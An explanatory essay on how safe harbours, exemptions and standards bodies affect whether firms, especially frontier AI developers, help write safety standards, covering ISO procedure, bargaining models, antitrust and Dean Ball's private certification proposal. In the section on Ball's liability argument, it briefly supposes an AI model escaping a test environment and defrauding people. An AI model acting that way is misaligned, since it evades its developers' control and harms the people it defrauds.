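# How safe harbours and exemptions affect whether firms help set safety standards, with frontier AI as the main case

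## What safe harbours, customary-practice exemptions and standards bodies are

A safety standard is a written specification of how to design, test or run something so that it is less likely to hurt people. Governments write some standards. Private organisations called standards bodies write many others, usually through committees on which engineers from the affected firms sit and often vote. Lawmakers then rely on these standards by citing them in statutes or giving some legal advantage to firms that follow them. Firms therefore have considerable influence over the rules that apply to them, and the system works only if they take part, agree to a demanding standard and then follow it.

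Two kinds of legal rule affect whether firms help set safety standards. A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, such as following a named standard. A customary-practice exemption excuses conduct that is ordinary in the industry, whether or not anyone has agreed a standard. Both kinds of rule are old, and American state legislatures have been writing safe harbours into AI bills since Colorado's AI Act of 2024.

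### Forms of legal protection, from strongest to weakest

A company is ordinarily liable for an injury its product causes if it failed to take reasonable care. Legal protections vary widely in how much they change this rule.

Immunity is the strongest protection because it stops the lawsuit altogether, however careless the company was. Under the U.S. Code's *Targeted liability protections for pandemic and epidemic products and security countermeasures*, those who make, distribute or administer vaccines and other emergency medical products are "immune from suit and liability" for losses that the products cause. When the government applied this statute to COVID-19, the only exception was for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct (Congressional Research Service, 2020). People with serious injuries could apply to a public compensation programme instead of suing.

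An exemption takes conduct outside a particular rule, so there is no breach to sue or prosecute over. Many American states, for example, exempt customary farming practices from their animal-cruelty laws. An exemption gives less protection than immunity because other laws may still apply to the same conduct.

With an affirmative defence, the lawsuit goes ahead, and the firm must raise and prove the defence. A firm that does so escapes liability even if the claimant has proved everything else. *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code offers this defence to companies that keep, and comply with, a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to an industry-recognised framework. Texas has a similar defence for AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes it as covering developers and deployers that comply with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US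 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or with another recognised framework.

A rebuttable presumption is weaker, since the court assumes that the firm behaved properly unless the other side proves otherwise. A Washington State bill, HB 2157, would give this presumption to companies that deploy AI under a risk management framework matching NIST's or one of similar rigour. The European Union has its own version, the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a product that meets one is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers, until someone shows otherwise.

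The last form of protection is evidence of reasonable care. The firm may tell the court that it followed a standard, and the court decides how much weight to give that. This requires no statute, and Fryc cites American decisions that admit industry guidelines as evidence on negligence without treating them as conclusive. The protection can fail in punitive damages cases, when a firm most wants it. One exception Fryc lists is a manufacturer that met industry standards but resisted safer designs because of their cost.

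One Californian bill, SB 813, went through the bottom three of these in eighteen months. The March 2025 version gave developers an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their model. The next version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. The text that became law in September 2026 only makes an audit against a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026, prints it alongside the earlier versions). Mondaq's legal commentary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of this wording unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

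The labels are also used loosely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the March 2025 version as "civil immunity", although a developer would still have had to go to court and prove its defence. The label was strictly wrong but understandable, because the developer would have had to prove little more than that it held a certificate on the day of the injury (claims of intentional misconduct were the one exception). It is much harder to prove that a cybersecurity programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework, since expert witnesses can disagree about that at length. How useful a defence is to a firm therefore depends on how easily the firm can prove it meets the condition, as well as on what the defence is called.

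### Protection a firm earns and protection it already has

The term "safe harbour" covers protections of different strengths. Ohio's is an affirmative defence, and Washington's would be a presumption. Both offer a firm protection in return for doing something it might not otherwise have done. If the condition is compliance with a standard that nobody has written yet, firms cannot get the protection until somebody writes it.

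A safe harbour's requirements can also change. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.03* ties the defence to the current version of each listed framework, so when a framework becomes stricter, a company relying on it must meet the new requirements or lose the defence.

A customary-practice exemption covers a firm that behaves as its competitors do. The firm doesn't have to do anything in return, such as join a committee or read a standard. If every firm in the industry runs the same risk, running that risk is exempt. Custom has a much weaker effect when it is only evidence, because a court can still decide that the whole industry has been careless. Under an exemption, the court can't consider that question.

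The kind of standard a safe harbour refers to also matters. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes technical standards, which specify things such as interfaces or test procedures, from management standards, which set out how an organisation should run its processes. The two texts that American AI bills cite most often, NIST's framework and ISO 42001 (from the International Organization for Standardization), are both about managing risk. Under many of these bills, a firm can therefore earn protection by having a sound process, without the bill specifying how safe the resulting model has to be.

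### How a consensus standard is made, and where a firm can stop it

One company's design can become a de facto standard, without any committee, if it is so widespread that everyone else has to accommodate it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that was for a time nearly indispensable for training AI models. Most standards, though, come from a formal process that aims for consensus, which means general agreement after an effort to address objections, not unanimity.

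The procedure at ISO is typical, except that its voting members are national standards organisations and not firms:

1. Someone proposes a standard. Members of the relevant committee vote for three months; a simple majority must approve, and at least five members must promise active support and nominate experts.
2. A working group of those experts drafts the text. They sit as individuals, not as delegates of their countries, and go through as many drafts as they need to agree among themselves.
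3. The parent committee comments on the draft and votes, again over as many rounds as consensus takes.
4. All member bodies get three months to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
5. A final yes-or-no vote follows, over two months, with the same thresholds.
6. ISO publishes the standard.

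A firm that dislikes the direction of a proposed standard can try to block or delay it at several stages. At the start, it can persuade national bodies not to offer experts, and the project won't begin if fewer than five are willing. The working group can't proceed until its experts agree, so one well-informed engineer with a long list of technical objections can delay it for months, and some of those objections will be valid. At the ballot, if 40 votes are cast, 11 against are enough to reject a draft that 29 supported and send it back to the committee. The firm can't vote in the ballot, but it can lobby the national bodies that do.

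In some American bodies, the members of the balloting group vote directly, and the rules do more to keep a lone objector from holding up the rest. The Laser Institute of America's *Z136 Consensus Process* describes how one such committee handles a "no" vote. The drafters must respond to every objection and make a good-faith effort to settle it. They then send any unresolved objections back to the voters, who may change their votes. An objector who still loses can appeal, first to the body that runs the committee and then to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), but only on whether the committee followed its procedures. ANSI approves the process and does not judge the content. A single company can therefore delay such a standard but needs allies to block it.

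A firm can also leave a standards body. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several early browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and set up the World Wide Web Consortium instead. Mueller and Yoo describe this as healthy competition between standards bodies, and in that case it probably was. But firms can also leave a committee because they find it too strict.

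### Joining, voting and following

A company can participate in a standard by helping to draft it, voting for it, or following it, and it can do any one of these without the others. It can send its best engineers to a committee for two years mainly to keep one clause out. It can vote for a standard and never apply it, because private standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Or it can leave the drafting to its rivals and adopt the finished text.

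The Ohio and Texas defences and the proposed Washington presumption all reward firms for following a standard, not for joining the body that writes it or voting on it. A firm that took no part in the drafting gets the same protection as one that did all of it. If safe harbours lead firms to help write standards, they must do so indirectly, because firms want a standard they can afford to meet. A firm that joins for this reason cares about the standard's content as much as its existence, and has an obvious motive to keep the requirements easy.

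### What a regulator can do with a standard

Regulators differ greatly in how much control they have over what a private body writes. In rough order of increasing control, a regulator may be able to:

- Recognise a standard, accepting an existing text as good enough for some legal purpose. A New York bill, S 1169, would let the state's attorney general designate qualifying standards. Most of the other bills that Fryc surveys leave open which ones count.
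- Approve it, so that the text has no legal force until the regulator agrees. The 2025 version of SB 813 gave California's attorney general a power like this over the plans of certifying bodies. The office could refuse a body or later revoke its status, but it could not alter a plan.
- Send it back to its authors for more work, without rewriting it. Lawyers call this a remand.
- Order a standard on a subject, leaving the authors to decide what goes in it.
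- Amend the text itself.
- Write and impose its own rule when the industry's is missing or inadequate, which is a fallback power.

Agencies hold odd combinations of powers over standards bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order that a reliability standard be written for the power grid but cannot write it itself, while the Securities and Exchange Commission can amend the rules of stock exchanges.

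Industry resists the last power most openly. Intermediate versions of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to develop standards for AI audits. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission, along with provisions for the state to develop minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards. BSA, a trade association of software companies, wrote to welcome the change. The remaining powers are near the top of the list. A state agency considers existing standards, sets criteria for the auditors it will designate as independent verification organisations (outside bodies with recognised expertise in assessing AI systems), and convenes working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire these auditors.

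### Frontier developers, and three views of what the law should offer

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models. Statutes define the category by computing power, revenue or both. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Developers can incorporate such practices only if they exist, and for the newest models, the people best able to identify them mostly work for the developers.

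Regulators rely on firms mainly because officials seldom have the staff to specify a good test for a system that its own makers are still learning to evaluate, and a mistake in a binding rule affects everyone who must obey it. Mueller and Yoo point to the Clipper Chip, an American government attempt in the 1990s to standardise encryption hardware with built-in access for law enforcement. Few adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government gave up within a few years. The example is somewhat weak support for their argument, because the chip was unpopular for its purpose as well as poorly engineered. They also acknowledge that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that diverge from the public's.

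There are three main positions on how the law should draw on firms' knowledge without leaving the decision about standards entirely to them. The first is that the law should protect firms from some liability when they meet an agreed standard, which gives them a reason to write a good standard and follow it. The second is that government should set the safety duties itself and leave liability in place, so that a standard helps a firm meet those duties but never excuses it from paying for harm. The third is that an industry body should write and enforce binding rules for its whole industry, under a government agency that can reject those rules and, in stronger versions, replace them.

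## When agreeing to a standard pays a firm

Economists developed most of the relevant theory in the 1990s and 2000s while studying pollution. Governments, especially in Europe, were signing hundreds of voluntary agreements with industry, and it wasn't obvious why a company would agree to spend money that brought in no revenue. One explanation was that companies feared something worse, as when German energy companies made voluntary commitments under threat of a carbon tax. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a polluter bargaining under such a threat. If talks fail, a law follows with some probability, and the polluter weighs the agreement against that risk.

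### The participation condition

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, write the comparison as an inequality. A firm signs if the agreement costs it no more than p times the cost of the threatened rule, plus (1 − p) times the cost of carrying on as it is, where p is the chance that the rule passes. Their firm faces no lawsuits. A company whose product might injure people does, whether or not it agrees to a standard, so liability belongs on both sides:

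**A + D ≤ pR + (1 − p)U**

- A is the cost of meeting the agreed standard.
- D is the liability the firm still expects after agreeing.
- p is the chance that the regulator imposes a rule if there is no agreement.
- R is the full cost of that rule to the firm, including any liability left under it.
- U is the liability the firm expects if nothing changes.

D and U are probability-weighted averages, so a 1% chance of paying 2,000 counts as 20. The right-hand side is the firm's expected cost of refusing the standard, so the firm will accept a standard that costs at most pR + (1 − p)U − D.

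The agreed standard may fall below this ceiling. The regulator also has a minimum, below which it would rather try for a law, and the two sides' bargaining power determines where they settle between these limits. Fleckinger and Glachant show that, in their model, there is always some room between the limits. The agreement is less strict than the ideal rule, but it is certain and saves the regulator the effort of getting a law passed. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, likewise find that a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that the agreed standard is generally stricter when a law is more likely.

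### A worked example

Suppose the threatened rule would cost a firm 100 and its present liability is 20. Agreeing to a standard reduces that liability to 10, or to 0 if the law adds a safe harbour. Under a customary-practice exemption the firm has no liability either way, so U and D are both 0. All these numbers are invented. They give the following ceilings on A:

| Legal position | U | D | Highest acceptable A at p = 0.3 | Highest acceptable A at p = 0.05 |
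|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | 20 | 0 | 44 | 24 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 34 | 14 |
| Customary-practice exemption | 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

At p = 0.3, a firm without the exemption expects refusal to cost 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. With a safe harbour, it has no liability left after agreeing, so agreeing pays if the standard costs less than 44. Without a safe harbour, it still faces 10 in lawsuit costs after agreeing, so the standard must cost less than 34.

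The safe harbour removes 10 of liability at either value of p, so it raises the ceiling by 10. People injured by the product lose an expected 10 in compensation, and the firm becomes willing to spend up to 10 more on safety. Whether the public gains depends on how much harm that spending prevents, which the inequality doesn't measure.

The exempt firm's only reason to agree is the threat of the rule. At p = 0.3 it would accept a standard costing up to 30, just 4 less than the ceiling for a firm with neither protection, because the exemption also spares it the 10 of liability after agreeing. At p = 0.05 it would accept a standard costing only up to 5, while a firm with neither protection would accept one costing up to 14. Most of the unprotected firm's reason to agree is liability, which accounts for 19 of the 24 it expects refusal to cost. An exemption therefore reduces firms' willingness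 to agree most when regulation is unlikely. If p were above 0.5 in this example, the exempt firm would accept a slightly costlier standard than a firm with neither protection.

An exemption also removes the benefit of a safe harbour, because a legislature can't reward a firm for agreeing to a standard by removing liability the firm doesn't have. Farms are roughly in this position in states that exempt customary farming practices from animal-cruelty law.

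A standard that costs a firm less than the rule may still protect people just as well. In *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, Barth, Brau and colleagues distinguish two ways firms save money by avoiding regulation. They may negotiate a lower target, which leaves the public worse off, or they may meet the same target at lower cost because they can choose the method. A standard costing 34 might protect people as well as an inefficient rule costing 100, or only a third as well, and the firm would be equally willing to sign in either case.

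The example also assumes that agreeing to a standard reduces liability, which it may not. Langpap (2015), in *Voluntary agreements and private enforcement of environmental regulation*, studies agreements in which a regulator offers relief from existing rules in return for environmental improvements. If the regulator lacks statutory authority to give that relief, the agreement can leave the firm more exposed to citizen lawsuits. With D at 25 and p at 0.05, the firm in the example would refuse even a standard that cost nothing. An official's informal promise of leniency is therefore a poor substitute for a safe harbour in statute.

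### How firms and regulators change the chance of a rule

Segerson and Miceli's 1998 model takes p as given, but in practice firms try to reduce it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models both the threatened law and its chance of passing, which depend partly on lobbying. In the example above, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.05 lowers a firm's expected cost by 20 if it can be sued and by 25 if it is exempt. The exempt firm has more reason to lobby because the rule would raise its cost from zero to 100.

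In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm can also reduce p by cutting a little of its pollution in advance. The regulator has to spend effort to get a law through the legislature, and it spends more when the law would achieve more. Early cuts leave less for the law to achieve, so the regulator tries less hard and p falls. The firm then bargains under a weaker threat of legislation. If voluntary measures cut p from 0.3 to 0.2, the ceiling for a firm with neither protection would fall from 34 to 26.

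In their model, such self-regulation helps the public if the regulator can only legislate, but harms it if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement. The harm disappears if p is fixed and the regulator's effort instead affects how strict the law is. This gives a regulator who plans to negotiate a standard reason not to treat AI companies' published safety policies as purely beneficial. The result is theoretical, though, and doesn't prove that companies publish these policies to head off legislation.

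### Voting among firms with different limits

Firms in the same industry have different ceilings on how costly a standard they would accept. A small company that would go bankrupt before paying a large judgment gains little from protection against liability, while a rich one gains more because it can expect claimants to pursue it. Suppose five firms have ceilings of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, a given standard costs each of them the same, and each votes for any standard that costs no more than its ceiling.

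Under a two-thirds rule, four of the five firms must agree. A standard costing 10 gets four votes and passes, but one costing 11 gets only three and fails. Under a simple majority, three votes are enough, so a standard costing 20 passes. The two-thirds rule therefore halves the cost of the strictest standard that can pass, even though every firm is as willing to agree as before. The industry that writes reliability standards for the American power grid also requires more than a simple majority.

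Under the two-thirds rule, the second-least willing firm therefore determines how strict a standard can pass. A safe harbour worth 10 to every firm would raise their limits to 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the strictest standard that could pass would rise from 10 to 20. If it were worth 10 only to the three firms most exposed to lawsuits, their limits would rise to 30, 40 and 50, but the strictest standard that could pass would stay at 10. A legal reward for agreement changes the standard only if it benefits the reluctant firms, which may have the least liability to escape.

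If a voluntary standard costing 10 passes, the firm with a limit of 5 can still ignore it. A firm with a limit of 40 can do more than the standard requires, but if a safe harbour protects anyone who meets its requirements, doing more gives the firm no further legal protection.

### Free-riding when agreement protects everyone

If some firms' agreement persuades the regulator to drop a rule for the whole industry, firms that refused to join benefit too. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and makes a profit of 100. Cutting emissions reduces profit by the square of the cut, so a cut of 2 costs 4 and a cut of 4 costs 16. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't manage this voluntarily. A firm's profit depends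 on what the other does:

| | Other firm joins | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This firm joins | 96 | 84 |
| This firm stays out | 100 | 64 |

If both firms join, each cuts 2 units. If only one joins, it must cut all 4 and the other cuts none. If neither joins, each cuts 2 units because of the tax and pays $32 on the remaining 8. A firm whose rival joins does better by staying out, with a payoff of 100 rather than 96. A firm whose rival stays out does better by joining, with a payoff of 84 rather than 64. The stable result is therefore that only one firm joins, and it makes all the cuts.

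With more firms, only as many join as are needed to make joining profitable. Any extra participant would leave, because it could do so without triggering the tax. The target is met, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, because a few firms make all the cuts. Harder targets make the agreement more fragile. With a target of 12 units, a firm acting alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax, so nobody joining is also a stable outcome.

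Dawson and Segerson conclude that free-riding doesn't ruin voluntary agreements, but Segerson and Miceli's 1997 paper finds that it can make agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson's result depends on firms that join being able to make up for those that don't. This works for pollution, where one firm's extra cuts can offset another's emissions, but much less well for safety. If one AI developer tests its models twice as thoroughly, a rival's untested model is no safer. A regulator could prevent free-riding by accepting an agreement only if every firm joins, but then a single refusal would block it.

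In the participation condition, a firm that is confident the others will avert the rule can treat p as 0. In the earlier example, it would then accept a standard costing up to 20 with a safe harbour, 10 with neither protection, and 0 with the exemption. A free-rider benefits when others avert a rule, but it doesn't get the safe harbour, which protects only firms that meet its condition. This is an advantage of safe harbours over threats of regulation, although it can't be worth more than the liability at stake. A customary-practice exemption weakens the incentive to join because it covers firms whether or not they join.

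### Antitrust risk

When competing firms write a standard together, they are making an agreement of a kind that American courts scrutinize under antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how this law applies to AI developers. The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts apply the ban in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The federal government, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and damages can be three times the actual loss.

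The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to writing standards. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a standards development organisation when it is developing standards, and an organisation that notifies the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act's clause on standards names the organisation, not the companies on its committees. A separate provision for joint ventures covers much joint research and testing but excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

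That exclusion matters for the most demanding safety standards. Felstead considers a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers pause work on a model, and on similar ones, when it fails tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that decides on its own to pause takes little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement. If companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an illegal restriction of output. An agreed standard on how to run a test is therefore much safer legally than one that obliges everyone to stop when a model fails. Government can remove the risk by requiring the pause by law, because companies can then comply without breaching antitrust law.

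Antitrust risk adds a cost to the left-hand side of the inequality. Suppose, again with invented figures, that joining a committee carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit over a loss of 100. With triple damages, the expected cost is 6, and the ceiling drops from 34 to 28. With damages limited to the actual loss, the ceiling drops only to 32. Firms that draft and vote bear this cost. A firm that waits and follows the published text by itself avoids most of it, so antitrust risk gives firms a further reason to leave the drafting to others.

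It is unclear how much the risk deters AI developers in practice. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had safe zones for firms with a combined market share of 20% or less and for research collaborations with at least three independent rivals, but these would probably not have helped the leading developers. Felstead thinks most joint safety work would survive a legal challenge and that uncertainty is the main deterrent. OpenAI and Anthropic did evaluate each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released.

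Europe has a similar difficulty. Barth and colleagues report that voluntary environmental agreements tend to work better in concentrated industries, but competition authorities worry most about agreements between competitors in those industries. Frontier AI is also a concentrated industry.

### Other costs and benefits the model omits

Concern for its reputation usually makes a firm willing to accept a stricter standard. Barth and colleagues list easier recruitment, better-motivated staff and smoother relations with regulators among the benefits of a good environmental record. Fear of a boycott has the same effect, and Innes and Sam (2008) include it among firms' motives for volunteering. The effect is weaker if outsiders can't tell a demanding standard from an easy one, because the firm can then get the same credit for agreeing to the easy one.

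A firm also gains more from agreeing when customers will pay more for a safer product or refuse to buy one without a certificate. It gains less when the standard makes the product slower or less useful and a rival outside the agreement sells one without those limits. Fleckinger and Glachant deal with market benefits by assuming that firms have already made every improvement that pays for itself, so A covers only what remains.

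Rivals' costs can make a firm more or less willing to agree to a standard. Innes and Sam also mention that a firm that can meet a standard more cheaply than its competitors may vote for it to burden them. This raises the most that firm will accept above what its liability and fear of regulation would justify, and lowers the most its competitors will accept. A firm that expects rivals to ignore the standard will also accept less, because it would bear a cost they don't.

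Insurers raise the ceiling if they charge less to firms that follow a standard, or won't cover firms that don't. Insurance can also lower the ceiling if a firm pays the same premium however carefully it behaves, because the insurer then bears the cost of additional lawsuits and U matters less to the firm's decision.

### Where the three positions disagree

Supporters of safe harbours want to reduce D. Their case is strongest when U is high and slow or divided lawmakers keep p low. If courts would rarely hold a developer liable, a safe harbour offers it little. U is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate for frontier AI, because it depends on how judges would treat kinds of harm they have seldom considered.

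Supporters of government duties want to raise p to 1, by passing the rule, and to leave liability alone. They doubt that firms need relief from liability as an extra incentive, and they object to reducing what people could recover if they are injured. Much of their disagreement with the other two camps is about R, and whether officials can write a rule whose safety benefit matches its cost. A threat to impose a bad rule can still influence firms, but only while they believe the regulator would carry it out.

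Supporters of a supervised industry body want to change who votes on a standard and what happens when the result is weak. If membership is compulsory, firms can't stay outside the body, and if the supervising agency can write its own rule, p stays high. If the agency can only reject a draft, p may be close to zero, and the industry can send back another draft that is almost as weak.

In the example, a safe harbour that reduces liability (D) by 10 raises a firm's ceiling by as much as increasing the chance of regulation (p) from 0.3 to 0.425. The safe harbour leaves injured people with less compensation. Threatening regulation takes political effort from the regulator and works only if firms believe the threat.

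## The case for rewarding compliance with legal protection

Liability makes a company careful only if being careful reduces what it expects to pay. Supporters of safe harbours doubt that it does for frontier AI developers. Nobody yet knows what a court would count as reasonable care in training a model, so a developer could spend heavily on testing and still lose to a jury that wanted more. In the participation condition, its expected liability after agreeing to a standard (D) stays close to what it was before (U), so agreeing saves it little. A safe harbour would settle in advance how much care is enough.

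*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) makes this case at length. Dean Ball wrote it while a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, and at Fathom, an AI policy organisation that sponsored California's SB 813. His proposal closely resembles early versions of that bill.

### Why Ball would protect developers from liability for misuse

Ball wants to remove only part of a developer's liability. He accepts that OpenAI should pay if someone slips and falls at its headquarters, or if one of its models escapes from a test environment and defrauds people. He objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model to harm someone else.

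Ball compares AI with other technologies on which the rest of the economy depends. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues an electricity supplier because a customer misused electricity. The comparison supports his case less than it first seems to because, as he says himself, many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Legislators kept control of them through regulation when they gave up control through liability. In Ball's scheme, private certifying bodies would have to do much of what regulators do for telephones.

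Ball's argument from foreseeability is stronger. Courts generally hold a manufacturer liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. A railway can be misused in a limited number of ways, but almost everything people do takes intelligence, so it is hard to name a misuse that the developer of a human-level AI could not have foreseen. Ball fears that the developer's liability would have no obvious limit.

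Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese start-up Monica AI built its agent, Manus, on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm had used Manus in a way that injured someone, Ball argues, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. Developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download would be even worse off. Ball expects any liability rule to hold them responsible however careful they were, because they could always have kept the weights private.

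Ball's last complaint is that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first rules for frontier AI. Most injury claims are dismissed or settled and leave no precedent, so those rules would come from whichever accidents happened to reach trial. He points to the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not get insurance or could not afford it, which he blames on the uncertainty of the liability system.

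He also reports that only about half of the money awarded in injury litigation reaches victims, against an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine compensation programme. But that programme pays people who can't easily sue, and Ball's proposal includes no such fund. Someone harmed by the misuse of a certified model would get nothing from the developer. They could still sue the user, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

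Ball's reward is valuable to developers because they don't know how courts will rule, which is the uncertainty he wants to remove. If developers came to expect courts to side with them, they would have little reason to comply with standards in exchange for protection. A safe harbour is therefore most attractive before courts have settled the question, when lawmakers also know least about how much compensation injured people would lose.

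### How the private governance scheme would work

Ball's scheme is voluntary for developers and has the following steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission with the power to license private standards bodies. A federal commission might include the director of NIST and other officials, along with members whom Congress and the president appoint.
2. Private organisations apply for licences. They must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
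3. Each licensed body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
4. A developer chooses a body and applies for certification, or stays out and keeps its ordinary liability.
5. The body audits each certified developer once a year and can withdraw protection from one that doesn't comply.
6. While it is certified, a developer has no tort liability (civil liability for injuring someone) for harm that others cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
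7. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and renews their licences. It can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring breaches.

The protection does not cover claims under civil rights, consumer protection or other statutes, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball wants the reward to match the risk, so if a legislature also wanted these bodies to certify models against algorithmic bias, it would have to offer protection from civil rights claims too.

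He also suggests weaker versions. The protection could apply only to incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, developers would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, developers could get only the presumption for every claim, though he expects that some would then decline to join.

Firms would influence these standards as customers, by choosing one certifier over another. They would not draft the standards or vote on them, so reluctant firms could not vote a standard down. But certifiers that want customers would have a reason to be lenient.

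### What would stop developers choosing the most lenient body

Ball's answer is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lenient body, and B's poorly supervised model then causes a major harm. If the commission revokes the body's licence in response, A loses its protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid lenient bodies.

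How well this works depends on how long A would remain unprotected. Suppose, to use invented figures, that protection is worth 10 a year to A and the lenient body's standard costs 3 a year less to meet. If getting a new certificate elsewhere took a year, revocation would cost A 10, so A would still do better with the lenient body unless the chance of revocation was above 30% a year. If it took three years, revocation would cost 30, and any chance above 10% a year would deter A. More certifiers would probably let A replace its certificate faster, so the competition Ball wants would weaken the deterrent he relies on.

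Officials might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. There are few frontier developers, and if most of them used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including careful companies. Ball calls the measure blunt and says he designed it that way so that the commission would reserve it for serious misconduct. A certifier could therefore be somewhat too lenient for years without losing its licence.

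Ball thinks the same scheme would test whether private governance works better than ordinary liability, because developers could compare the two and choose. Their choice would show which one suits developers, but it would be little evidence of which is safer, because people who might be injured don't get to choose.

### Why private bodies should write the standards

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards on broader grounds that don't depend on a liability shield. They call private standards a "second-best" approach. The best system would be accountable to the public, technically expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for instance, and detailed technical rules go out of date. They borrow the term "nirvana fallacy" from the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting an institution because it falls short of an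 unattainable ideal. They therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it exists, including recent state AI laws and the EU's AI Act.

Mueller and Yoo find that private standards have four advantages on that comparison. Firms can try competing standards and learn which ones work. The committees draw on people close to the technology. They can respond quickly when it changes, and their standards can apply across borders, unlike a state law. Mueller and Yoo concede that private standards don't bind anyone, may lack democratic legitimacy and are open to capture by industry. They think careful design of the institutions and some government support can keep these problems manageable.

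Ball adds reasons to doubt the alternative, supervision by government agencies. He thinks agencies are slow to adopt new technology, which matters if supervising AI will require AI tools, and that legislatures may underfund even agencies they support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, yet the bureau has outdated computer systems and too little money. Philanthropists, however, are already willing to fund AI governance. Ball also expects developers to share sensitive safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

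He also worries that AI companies and other industries could capture government. A single regulator with broad powers over AI would give lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies one place to lobby for rules that protect their own work from competition. This concern is reasonable for a general AI regulator, but it applies less to an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks, since a rule about testing models for help with biological weapons would do little to protect a law firm's income.

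The claim that private bodies are faster needs qualifying. At ISO, the three fixed ballots take eight months, not counting drafting. Ball's certifiers could move much faster because each would publish its own standard without waiting for its critics to agree. But they would then lose much of the open deliberation that Mueller and Yoo count among the main advantages of private standards, so supporters of this position can't assume that the same body will offer both speed and broad participation.

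### What state laws reward

American legislatures have mostly taken a simpler route than Ball's and offered protection to firms that follow an existing text. Fryc surveys these measures, which differ in what a firm has to do and in whose claims it is protected from:

| Measure | What the firm must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 (law, 2025) | Comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised one | An affirmative defence |
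| Colorado, AI Act as passed in 2024 | Comply with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or another recognised one, which the Act also required of deployers | An affirmative defence against action by the state attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 3502 and SB 3590; Maryland, HB 712; Vermont, H 792 (bills) | Developers: test and audit in line with "industry best practices" and file a data sheet. Deployers: adopt a risk framework that incorporates outside standards | A safe harbour from product liability lawsuits |
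| Washington, HB 2157 (bill) | Follow NIST's framework or ISO 42001 | A presumption of compliance with the bill itself, and a further rebuttable presumption for deployers |

The Illinois, Maryland, Vermont and Washington measures were still pending when Fryc surveyed them, so they are better evidence of what legislators were considering than of what the law offers firms.

Colorado's AI Act required deployers, the companies that put AI systems to use, to run a risk management programme in line with a recognised framework, and it rewarded compliance with a legal defence. Developers had no such duty but could also use the defence, which gave them a reason to adopt a framework voluntarily. The defence protected firms only from the attorney general, not from lawsuits by injured people. A state working group has since proposed a revision of the Act that drops the references to outside standards,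 which would remove both the duty and the reward.

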